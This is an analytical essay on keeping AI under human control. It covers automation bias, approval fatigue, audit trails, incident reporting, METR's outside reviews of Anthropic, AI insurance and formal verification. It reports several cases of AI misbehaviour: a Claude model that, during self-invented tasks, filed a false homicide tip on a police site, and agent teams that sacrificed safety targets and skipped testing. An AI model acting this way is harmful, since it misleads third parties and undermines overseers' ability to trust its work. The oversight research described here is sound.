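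Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer and check less carefully. It can lead people to follow bad advice or miss a danger because the computer gave no warning. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. By contrast, judges in several parts of the United States often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, and this use of their control made racial disparities worse.

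Green cites an encouraging case in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But he argues that requiring human oversight usually makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its vendor blame the official who failed to correct it. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. This would move human control much earlier, to the decision whether to adopt the system.

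Long use of automation may also leave people less able to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators who rarely have to intervene get little practice for the emergencies when they must. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. They cite reports of fading skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Some of this evidence is early or self-reported, and reduced brain connectivity during one essay does not show a lasting loss of skill. The older research on automation is a stronger reason to take the risk seriously. Shneiderman acknowledged in 2020 that loss of skill and fading attention were unsolved problems for his approach.

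The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly controlled the agent before and after it worked. They set limits, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the code it produced, but rarely watched it work. When reviewing, many assumed the agent had followed its plan, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer still read and approved every line. Because the developers were mostly experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, the researchers expect other users to have more trouble.

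Asking for approval at every step has not solved the problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running a command or changing a file, and that people eventually stopped paying attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

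A user who refuses only 3% of requests may still be careful, because most requests are probably harmless. The same rate could come from a user who refuses exactly the right requests or from one who refuses at random and so stops only 3 of every 100 harmful commands. To tell them apart, an employer could plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the user catches, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

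Anthropic says that automated checks matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and it has made them the default on most of its plans. Outside tests would be more convincing, because Anthropic chose the measures and benefits when its agents run for longer. Its finding still fits older evidence that people are poor at routine checking. People may be better at deciding when to step in. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners do but also interrupt the agent more often.

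Mitchell and colleagues propose many other remedies, including breaks, rotating staff and regular practice without AI. The hospital could ask its doctors to write their own order for one patient in 20 before seeing the agent's draft. This would keep them in practice and show how often they disagree with the agent when it has not influenced them. It would also take time. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance.

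### Measuring control

Shneiderman concedes that engineers have no agreed way to place a product on his two axes, and he calls for objective measures of control and autonomy for different kinds of task. Without them, people can place a product wherever suits their argument. He praises lifts for combining substantial automation with appropriate human control, although a passenger does little more than press buttons. He also wrote that self-driving cars in 2020 had inadequate human control. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination much as someone in a lift chooses the floor, so it isn't obvious why only the lift passenger has enough control.

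Researchers have since broken control into parts that are easier to test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. The Social Science Research Council's abstract of the report adds that these people must be able to act before a small deviation becomes a serious failure.

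An engineer could test each of these conditions. For the hospital agent, the tests would measure how many planted overdoses doctors notice, how many of those they correct, and how many corrections reach the ward before a nurse gives the medicine. If doctors notice 80% of the overdoses, correct 90% of those, and 95% of the corrections arrive in time, the hospital prevents about 68% of the overdoses. This percentage measures effective control, and it could be low even if a doctor approves every order.

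### Tasks that force a trade-off

For any single decision, either the person or the computer must have the final say. The camera seems to avoid the trade-off because taking a photograph involves many decisions, and the photographer makes some while the camera makes the rest. When she touches the screen to move the focus, she takes over that decision. One could therefore describe Shneiderman's second dimension as the old scale applied separately to each decision, which is close to what Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed for stages of a task. His advice still applies, because a designer has to work out which decisions matter to the user and leave those to her.

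Designers have to trade human control against automation when a computer makes the most important decisions better than people do. In 2020 Shneiderman doubted that within a decade cars would drive themselves safely while passengers slept or read, and he favoured adding features such as collision avoidance step by step. Waymo's driverless cars are now in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Giving passengers a steering wheel would increase their control but probably cause more injuries. Shneiderman did expect drivers to become less necessary as cars improved, with regional centres supervising thousands of cars, so a robotaxi fleet may satisfy him if its operators have enough control, even though its passengers have given up theirs.

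### Agents that act too fast or in too great numbers

Suppose a pharmacist supervises 30 agents, and each asks for approval six times an hour. If a careful check takes one minute, she has three hours of checking to do every hour. She will have to approve some requests without reading them, let the agents wait, or allow them to do more without asking. RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI* makes the same point about teams of coding agents, whose output increasingly depends on how much a person can understand.

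Shneiderman has argued about agents for decades. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) places today's agent products in a history that includes his debate with the computer scientist Pattie Maes over whether people should operate software directly or delegate to it. According to course slides from the University of Washington, in 1997 he stressed users' control and sense of completion, while Maes pointed to the growing complexity of systems and data.

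Shneiderman (2026) maintains his position in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list. He objects to the word "agent" because it makes a computer seem like a person. He writes that only people have intentions and that AI is a tool or "supertool". He would add control panels with buttons, sliders and menus to chatbots, so that users can recognise options instead of thinking of them. He says most users do not know about ChatGPT's 25 built-in styles, for instance.

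The information scientist Chirag Shah replied that AI is technically a tool, but that calling it "just a tool" may understate its effects. Unlike a hammer, it can change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn and obscure who is accountable. The researcher Ryen White wrote to Shneiderman that questions of control are especially interesting now that AI can carry out long, complex tasks and coordinate several agents. A control panel helps users state what they want at the start, but it does little for the pharmacist with 180 requests an hour.

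Shneiderman's older work contains a better answer. The pain-relief machine enforces its lockout automatically, using a limit that people chose in advance. The hospital could likewise set maximum doses that 30 agents cannot exceed and have the pharmacist review only unusual orders. OpenAI's automatic stop for research models that get internet access works the same way. In both cases, automation makes human control more effective, as Shneiderman's framework predicts. But such limits cover only the dangers that someone has foreseen. For the rest, the hospital would have to run fewer agents or slow them down, giving up some automation for control.

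### Which human has control

The pain-relief machine is an unusually easy case because the patient who squeezes the trigger is also the person who feels the pain. The user of the program that ranks job applicants is a recruiter. A designer could follow all six Prometheus Principles and give the recruiter a clear display, adjustable criteria and an undo button without the applicants knowing that the program existed. The recruiter could also use her control to treat people unfairly, as the judges did when they detained defendants whom the software had recommended for release.

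In *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology to a 2021 article by Shneiderman, three readers endorsed his "humans first" approach but wanted to go further by putting "human values first". They would involve a wider range of people in design, give users the final say, offer redress, and have regulators consider people with "little or no voice of their own". Broader versions of human-centred AI include similar requirements.

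These demands can conflict. If an applicant could veto her own rejection, the recruiter would no longer have the final say. Without a veto, she could do little more than complain. The controls useful to her would differ from the recruiter's: notice that a program ranked her, a way to correct mistakes in her application, and review by someone with the authority to change the result. An engineer could build all of these, but the employer pays for the program and has little reason to ask for them.

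## Shneiderman's fifteen recommendations for teams, organisations and industry

Shneiderman addresses his fifteen recommendations to engineering teams, their managers and the outside bodies that oversee an industry. The managers and outside bodies matter because a vendor will build controls for job applicants only if its managers fund them or someone outside the company insists on them.

### Defining a quality by the practice behind it

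Shneiderman defines reliability, safety and trustworthiness by the practices that produce them, whereas reliability engineers define reliability by results, such as how often a system fails. In his account, reliable systems come from sound technical work, such as testing and detailed record-keeping. Safe systems come from a management culture in which leaders commit to safety and staff report problems. Trustworthy systems come from independent oversight by bodies outside the organisation that builds or runs them.

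An inspector with access to a vendor can check its practices, such as whether it tests its software and investigates complaints, before anyone gets hurt. A failure rate of one in a billion hours is too low to measure before release. People also carry out these practices, so Metzinger's objection to calling machines trustworthy has less force here.

However, as with Europe's standard for quality management, a company can follow every practice while its program keeps ranking people badly, so someone still has to measure the results.

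Shneiderman starts from Francis Fukuyama's view that trust grows in a community whose members behave honestly and predictably, and concludes that respected overseers will raise trust. He prefers the word "trustworthy" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it. This creates a problem for his definition of trustworthiness, because a respected overseer can also raise trust in a bad system if it examines the wrong things or cannot publish what it finds.

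### The fifteen recommendations

The table follows the numbered list that Shneiderman (2020) published as *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*. The last column gives the older practice behind each recommendation, where he names one.

| Level | Recommendation | What it requires | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 1. Audit trails and analysis tools | Record actions so that analysts can reconstruct failures and near misses | Flight recorders |
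| Team | 2. Software engineering workflows | Do more work on users' needs and on collecting, cleaning and labelling data | Ordinary software engineering |
| Team | 3. Verification and validation testing | Test on many benchmark tasks, with fresh data for each context | Certification tests in civil aviation |
| Team | 4. Bias testing | Check data and results for unfair treatment | None named |
| Team | 5. Explainable user interfaces | Let people find out why a system made a decision and whether to challenge it | None named |
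| Organisation | 6. Leadership commitment to safety | State the commitment often and deal openly with failures | Hospitals |
| Organisation | 7. Hiring and training for safety | Put safety in job descriptions and run training exercises | Healthcare, among other fields |
| Organisation | 8. Reporting of failures and near misses | Collect reports and publish them | Aviation and drug safety |
| Organisation | 9. Internal review boards | Meet every month about failures, near misses and plans | Hospital review boards |
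| Organisation | 10. Alignment with industry standards | Join standards groups and measure how mature the company's processes are | Maturity models for software companies |
| Industry | 11. Government regulation | Set rules that improve products without blocking innovation | Car safety and fuel efficiency |
| Industry | 12. External audits by accounting firms | Review AI projects and recommend improvements | Financial auditing |
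| Industry | 13. Insurance | Set conditions for cover and compensate for failures | Building insurance and building codes |
| Industry | 14. Non-governmental organisations | Develop principles and press companies to fix faults | Consumer and product-testing groups |
| Industry | 15. Professional bodies and research institutes | Write voluntary standards and study new problems | Engineering standards bodies |

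Shneiderman's February 2020 draft also listed companies with a proven record of building technology as independent overseers. The October list sensibly leaves them out, since a company cannot independently oversee itself. A later survey, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), moves government regulation to a fourth level above industry.

According to a summary in Research Features, no industry is likely to adopt all fifteen recommendations, and each still needs research to validate it. Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. The list does not rank the recommendations or estimate their costs, so a small vendor would have to guess where to start.

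### Audit trails

An audit trail records each action, who or what took it, and when. Shneiderman would like every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. For the hospital agent, the trail would include the model version, the parts of the patient's record the agent read, the order it drafted, any change the doctor made and the time of each approval. After the night when a patient received two blood thinners, an analyst could see when each doctor had approved each order and search for other patients who had nearly had the same accident.

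Engineers have to decide what to record. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), a paper about software that companies use to assess their own compliance, recommends storing the user's identity, the model's standing instructions and a hash of its output. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. An outside auditor can use it to confirm that a saved answer is the original. The auditor cannot use it to recover an answer that nobody saved, so the hospital would have to keep the orders as well.

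They also have to decide what happens when logging fails. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (2026) describes an agent that builds business dashboards. It stops if its approval or policy checks fail, but carries on if its audit log fails. This is reasonable for dashboards. A hospital has a harder choice, because stopping an agent could leave patients without medicine, but if the agent continues without a log, nobody may be able to explain an injury.

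Even a complete audit trail is useless if nobody reads it. Thirty agents that each make six requests an hour produce 4,320 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and a pharmacist read a random 1% of the log, she would take about 23 days on average to reach the first harmful request, and she would still have to recognise it.

The comparison with aviation does not extend to who controls the records. After a plane crash, government investigators take the flight recorder and publish their findings. An AI company keeps its own logs and usually decides who sees them. Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep these logs for at least six months. An applicant who learned a year after her rejection that the program had marked women down might find that the record of her ranking no longer existed.

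### Reporting failures and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses happen far more often than accidents, so an organisation that studies them can find a weakness before it injures anyone. Shneiderman's main model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report problems in confidence. The system is run by NASA, which does not regulate aviation, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings that the whole industry can use.

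AI companies have begun to publish reports of this kind. One, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), concerned a false tip about a murder. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case.

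The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Landymore reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) that the police objected to waiting months to hear about it.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Ava Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company told the police within about three weeks of finding out. Anthropic could trace the tip to a particular model and task, so it presumably had a record that nobody had examined.

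Reporting laws would have done little here. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the 15 days start only when the developer discovers it. The law also defines these incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover a tip that ended up as spam. Since August 2025 the EU has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it also defines mainly by serious harm. These laws are more like the rules for investigating plane crashes than the system for near misses.

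Another failure, like the false tip, was detected late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A company cannot report a failure it has not noticed, so a reporting system needs someone to search the audit trails for failures.

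AI companies also have less incentive to report mistakes than pilots, who get confidentiality and some protection from punishment when they do. An AI company that reports a mistake attracts press coverage. Anthropic published its account anyway and notified the agencies involved, and in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. But when reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses many incidents may look more dangerous than one that discloses none.

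### Making someone responsible for safety

Shneiderman's organisational recommendations assume that problems go unsolved when nobody feels responsible for them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested a similar idea on teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In the main experiment, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared each team with a single agent doing the whole job.

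The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100 patients. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Each agent in a team concentrated on its own part of the program, and teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix problems they noticed.

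The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows some of the results across the models, relative to an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Additional share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 13 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

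Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. Giving that responsibility to a single safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better with some models than others. Combining the safety lead with a written specification was the most dependable approach.

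Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Accounting for whether a team had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the average difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well in a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Combining the lead with the specification again helped most in that experiment, but one model's teams remained 8 points below its single agents.

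The study gives some indirect support to recommendation 6. The idea came from research on people, including experiments on bystanders in emergencies and Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The agents' behaviour therefore fits what social scientists already believed, but Claude models learn from human writing, so they might simply be reproducing a human pattern. The agents also had no careers to protect and no boss who would punish them for delaying a release. Those pressures might keep a human safety lead quiet even if they saw the danger and had the authority to act.

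The result is more useful as a hypothesis for managers to test. The experiment suggests that companies may achieve little by saying that safety is everyone's job unless they also make it one particular person's job. That person, like other human overseers, needs more than a title. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes this point about reviewers in general, and it also applies to the review boards in recommendation 9.

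### External audits

Shneiderman suggests that accounting firms could review AI projects much as they examine a company's records to judge whether its accounts are accurate. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes a fuller proposal from 2021 by Gregory Falco, Shneiderman and others. They want companies to make annual audits routine, and they expect courts and government agencies to require them later, as happened in finance.

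In 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out an outside review of this kind on Anthropic's public statements about its own research. In August Anthropic published a risk report that discussed, among other dangers, how much AI was speeding up AI development. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

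METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore literally true on this indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

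In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the company's own figures came to 2.

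In October, METR made a separate estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The estimate covers every cause of faster progress, including some unrelated to AI, so it is not a direct correction of the August number.

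METR's independence has varied from one review to the next. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The table compares the terms with those of the November assessment.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
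|---|---|---|
| September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit it, after which METR approved the final version |
| October | Only the internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
| November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

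The deepest review was also the hardest for readers to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

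Financial auditors also see confidential records, but they work to published standards of evidence, and a regulator can inspect their files. AI evaluators have nothing comparable, so a reader who doubts METR's judgement has no way to get it checked. METR did keep control of its methods and conclusions and had the right to say where a redaction mattered, which is considerably better than an audit with undisclosed gaps.

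The reviews seem to have had some effect on the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. On 10 November, five days after METR's latest reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not fully accept METR's reading. The timing suggests that METR's reviews led to the change, but does not prove it.

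### Insurance

Insurance can reward safety as well as compensate victims. Suppose the hospital agent leads to one claim of £500,000 every ten years. An insurer would need about £50,000 a year to cover the claims, before its own costs and profit. If an independent dose limit halved the number of claims, the insurer could charge £25,000 a year less, and the hospital would save money if the limit cost less than that. The insurer might also refuse to cover an agent without such a limit. Falco, Shneiderman and their co-authors expected insurers to put pressure on large companies in this way, for instance by charging lower premiums for self-driving cars with good safety records.

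To set a premium, an insurer has to know how often claims will arise. Self-driving cars come closest to having the public record this requires. AI agents still have no comparable record, so an insurer has to guess, and it will either charge a lot for its uncertainty or decline to cover them.

Some insurers have declined to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, made new standard clauses available in the United States that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A hospital whose insurer adopts such a clause might discover after an injury involving generative AI that its policy does not pay.

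Others have started to sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This resembles what Shneiderman had in mind, because the insurer has to test the product before it can price the policy. It also introduces a new measure of failure, a drop from the tool's initial performance, so a ranking program that was unfair from the start and stayed equally unfair would not count as failing by this measure.

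Shared models are harder to insure. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer can pay for a few each year from everyone's premiums. If 5,000 hospitals use the same model and an update makes it misread decimal points, they may all claim in the same month. Building insurers face a similar problem with earthquakes, which they often exclude or cover only with government help. Insurers are therefore least likely to cover the most damaging failures.

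### Cost, competition and independence

Shneiderman records several objections to his own proposals. Some critics say that AI develops too quickly for most teams to keep audit trails and test extensively. He replies that companies now release partly tested software, and that the extra effort pays for itself by reducing injuries, damage and costs. This is plausible for the hospital, which pays when a patient sues. It is much less plausible for the vendor of the ranking program, because rejected applicants rarely find out that the program misjudged them, so preventing those mistakes would save the vendor little money.

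Sceptics also expect competition and short deadlines to keep companies' commitment to safety modest and short-lived. Shneiderman recommends that companies publish annual safety reports, with standard measures and independent oversight. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, when it published two risk reports and both received outside reviews. The reviewers found a weakness in each report, which partly supports his recommendation. But redactions were made for competitive reasons, so the pressure that oversight is meant to counteract limited what the reviewers could publish. There were also no standard measures, so METR and Anthropic could describe the same indicator differently.

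A third objection is that industry experts dominate professional bodies and push for weaker standards. Shneiderman proposes bringing in a wider range of people and publishing reports of failures. Consumer groups did help to draft Europe's first AI standard, but drafting takes years of meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity. Inviting charities to take part does not remove this advantage unless somebody also pays for their time.

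Shneiderman sees close relationships between audit firms and their clients as a strength, because they make clients more likely to follow the auditors' advice. But they can also make auditors reluctant to criticise. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. The US Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a body to inspect auditors.

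Changing who pays auditors can make audits more reliable. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported pollution much more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

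Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment but did not pay it, so money is not the main worry. But METR still needs the company's permission to see anything, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. An evaluator that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to be tactful. METR published an unwelcome conclusion, which suggests that it resisted this pressure, but a law guaranteeing access would also protect less determined auditors.

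### Evidence and analogy

The strength of the evidence for the recommendations varies considerably. It is strongest for testing, which has repeatedly found faults in AI systems that developers had missed. There is also evidence that outside pressure works. Shneiderman cites the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that got large companies to reduce racial and gender bias in their facial recognition products within two years. METR's reviews show that an outside evaluator with enough access can find relevant figures that a company's public report leaves out. None of this evidence measures how many people these practices protected from harm.

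The argument for audit trails, incident reporting and hospital-style review boards relies mostly on the experience of older industries. It is strongest for audit trails, because people investigating an AI failure need a record of events, as crash investigators do. Incident reporting transfers less easily, because aviation's system also depends on confidentiality, protection for the person reporting and an organisation that studies the reports, and AI companies have so far adopted mainly the reporting itself.

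The case for insurance rests on analogy until insurers have enough data to connect premiums to safety. Leadership commitment, safety-oriented hiring and maturity models are sensible management advice, but the case for them also rests on analogy, and nobody appears to have tested them on AI companies. Explainable interfaces have been tested, with mixed results.

Filling some of these gaps would take fairly few resources. A hospital group could name a safety lead for its AI agents at a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and plant the same harmless test errors at every hospital. After six months, it could compare how many errors each half caught and how long they took to report them.

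## Formal verification: Wing's account of trustworthy AI

Jeannette Wing looks mainly to formal verification to make AI trustworthy, whereas Shneiderman relies on good practice and outside supervision. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a given range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. Such a proof rules out failure within that range, while failure-free trials can show only that failures are rare.

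### Seven more properties

Wing starts from the six properties of trustworthy computing and adds seven more for AI:

- Accuracy: how well does the system do on new data, compared with the data that developers used to train and test it?
- Robustness: how much does the result change when the input changes?
- Fairness: are the results unbiased?
- Accountability: who or what is responsible for the result?
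- Transparency: can an outside observer see how the system produced the result?
- Interpretability or explainability: can someone justify the result in terms that a person understands?
- Ethics: did people collect the data ethically, and will they use the results ethically?

Wing allows for further properties "yet to be identified". The properties overlap, and some conflict, so a developer might have to accept lower accuracy to get a fairer model. The accountability question is oddly worded, because "who or what" is responsible allows the answer to be a machine, which is the mistake Freiman warned about. Students' notes on a lecture, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), show that Wing was still teaching much the same list four years later.

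### From programs to data

Wing writes the basic task of verification as M ⊨ P, where M is a program or a mathematical model of a system, P is a property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose M is the software that passes the hospital agent's drafts to the pharmacy, and P is "no order reaches the pharmacy before a doctor approves it". Engineers use a verification tool to try to prove that P holds for every possible sequence of events. If P is false, the tool may find a counterexample, such as an unapproved order that reaches the pharmacy when two doctors open the same draft at once, and engineers can then fix the fault.

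Companies including Intel, IBM and Amazon formally verify parts of their hardware and software. Wing spent a year at Microsoft while its SLAM project was using formal methods to find bugs in device drivers, the programs that let a computer use its printer or graphics card. At the time, faulty drivers caused a significant share of Windows crashes.

A program's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so engineers often add an environment, E, and write E, M ⊨ P. For the hospital, E might include the assumption that only the doctor can use her account. If she leaves a computer logged in and somebody else approves an order, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to that ward. Wing's example is a self-driving car, with traffic, roads and pedestrians in E. If engineers treat the whole car as M, they can state that it must keep a safe distance from any object. If they tried to verify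 only the vision system, they might have to define "pedestrian" mathematically, which nobody knows how to do.

Wing proposes a third form, D, M ⊨ P, for models that learn from data. M is now the trained model, and D describes both the data developers already have and the "unseen data" the model will process in use.

Wing gives two reasons why this form is harder to prove. One is that AI models are "inherently probabilistic" and P is often a statement about rates or averages, so tools must handle real numbers and probabilities as well as true-or-false logic. This is right about P but overstated about M. Wing describes the numbers on a neural network's connections as probabilities, but they can be negative or larger than 1, and a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. Language models often generate words partly at random, but for a classifier most of the uncertainty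 comes from the inputs.

Her other reason, the role of data, is therefore the more important one. Suppose the program that ranks job applicants invites 40% of those with local work experience and 20% of those without, whether they are men or women. Let P be the property that the program invites men and women at rates within 2 percentage points of each other, one of many possible definitions of fairness. This year half the men and half the women have local experience, so the program invites 30% of each and P holds. Next year a local factory closes and its former workers apply, so that 80% of the men but still only half the women have local experience. The program then invites 36% of the men and 30% of the women, so P is false, although nobody has changed the model.

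To prove P in advance, someone would have had to describe next year's applicants before they applied. Wing sees a circularity here, because engineers would probably describe unseen data using the same assumptions they made when they built the model. She suggests that engineers either check D separately with statistical tools or start with a description simple enough to check by hand and refine it as verification exposes problems. Both methods would catch some bad assumptions, but the vendor could not have used either to predict that the factory would close.

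### What "for all" covers

A traditional proof might show that a program returns a positive number for all whole numbers it receives. Engineers don't expect a ranking program to give sensible results for every possible input, such as a shopping list, so they have to decide which inputs "for all" should cover. In the slides for a talk called *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2024) distinguishes several possibilities. The table applies them to the ranking program.

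| "For all" covers | What the vendor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Small numerical changes to one input | No small change to the numbers in this application alters the decision |
| Meaningful changes to one input | Rewording this application without changing its content does not alter the decision |
| One population | The program is fair to applicants like last year's |
| A stated class of populations | The program is fair to any group of applicants sufficiently similar to last year's |
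| Every possible population | The program is fair to any conceivable group of applicants |

A model only has to work on data that the real world could produce, so Wing does not ask for proofs about every possible population. She would like a recruiting tool to be fair to any future applicants who are "similar" to the ones it learned from, but "similar" is hard to define. If the vendor defines it too strictly, the proof may not cover next year's applicants. With too loose a definition, the tool will probably be unfair to some group that the definition includes, in which case it cannot be proved fair.

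The slides also report research by Debmalya Mandal, Wing and others on classifiers designed to be fair. Some became unfair when the researchers gave certain people in the data more weight, much as the factory closure did. The researchers then trained a classifier to stay fair across a class of such changes.

The right choice also depends on the task. In her 2021 article, Wing points out that software for spotting cars on the road should ignore a dent in a car's door, but software for inspecting new cars in a factory should not. A proof that a network ignores dents would therefore show that it is unsuitable for factory inspection, even though the same property is desirable on the road.

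### A proof by interval bounds

A simple way to prove a property for a whole range of inputs is to calculate with the range itself. For example, a tiny network might decide whether to invite an applicant to an interview. The applicant's details give x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the vendor wants to prove that changing either number by up to 0.1 would not alter the decision. So x1 can be anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], and x2 anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1].

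The network calculates h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The network invites the applicant if h1 + h2 − 1 is positive. The proof has four steps:

1. x1 + x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. x1 − x2 is also at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
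3. Both ranges are entirely positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h1 and h2 both lie in [0.8, 1.2].
4. h1 + h2 − 1 is therefore at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is positive.

The network will invite the applicant for every combination of x1 and x2 in the range, and the vendor has not had to test any of them.

The vendor may also want to prove that h1 − h2 stays below 0.3. The same method gives a lowest value of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and a highest value of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it cannot prove the claim. The claim is still true, because h1 − h2 = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which has a real range of [−0.2, 0.2]. The method fails because it treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently. In fact, h1 can equal 1.2 only when x1 is 1.1, and h2 can equal 0.8 only when x1 is 0.9, so h1 and h2 cannot take these values at the same time.

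Researchers call such a method "sound" because it never proves anything false, but "incomplete" because it sometimes fails to prove something true. A failed proof therefore does not mean the network is faulty.

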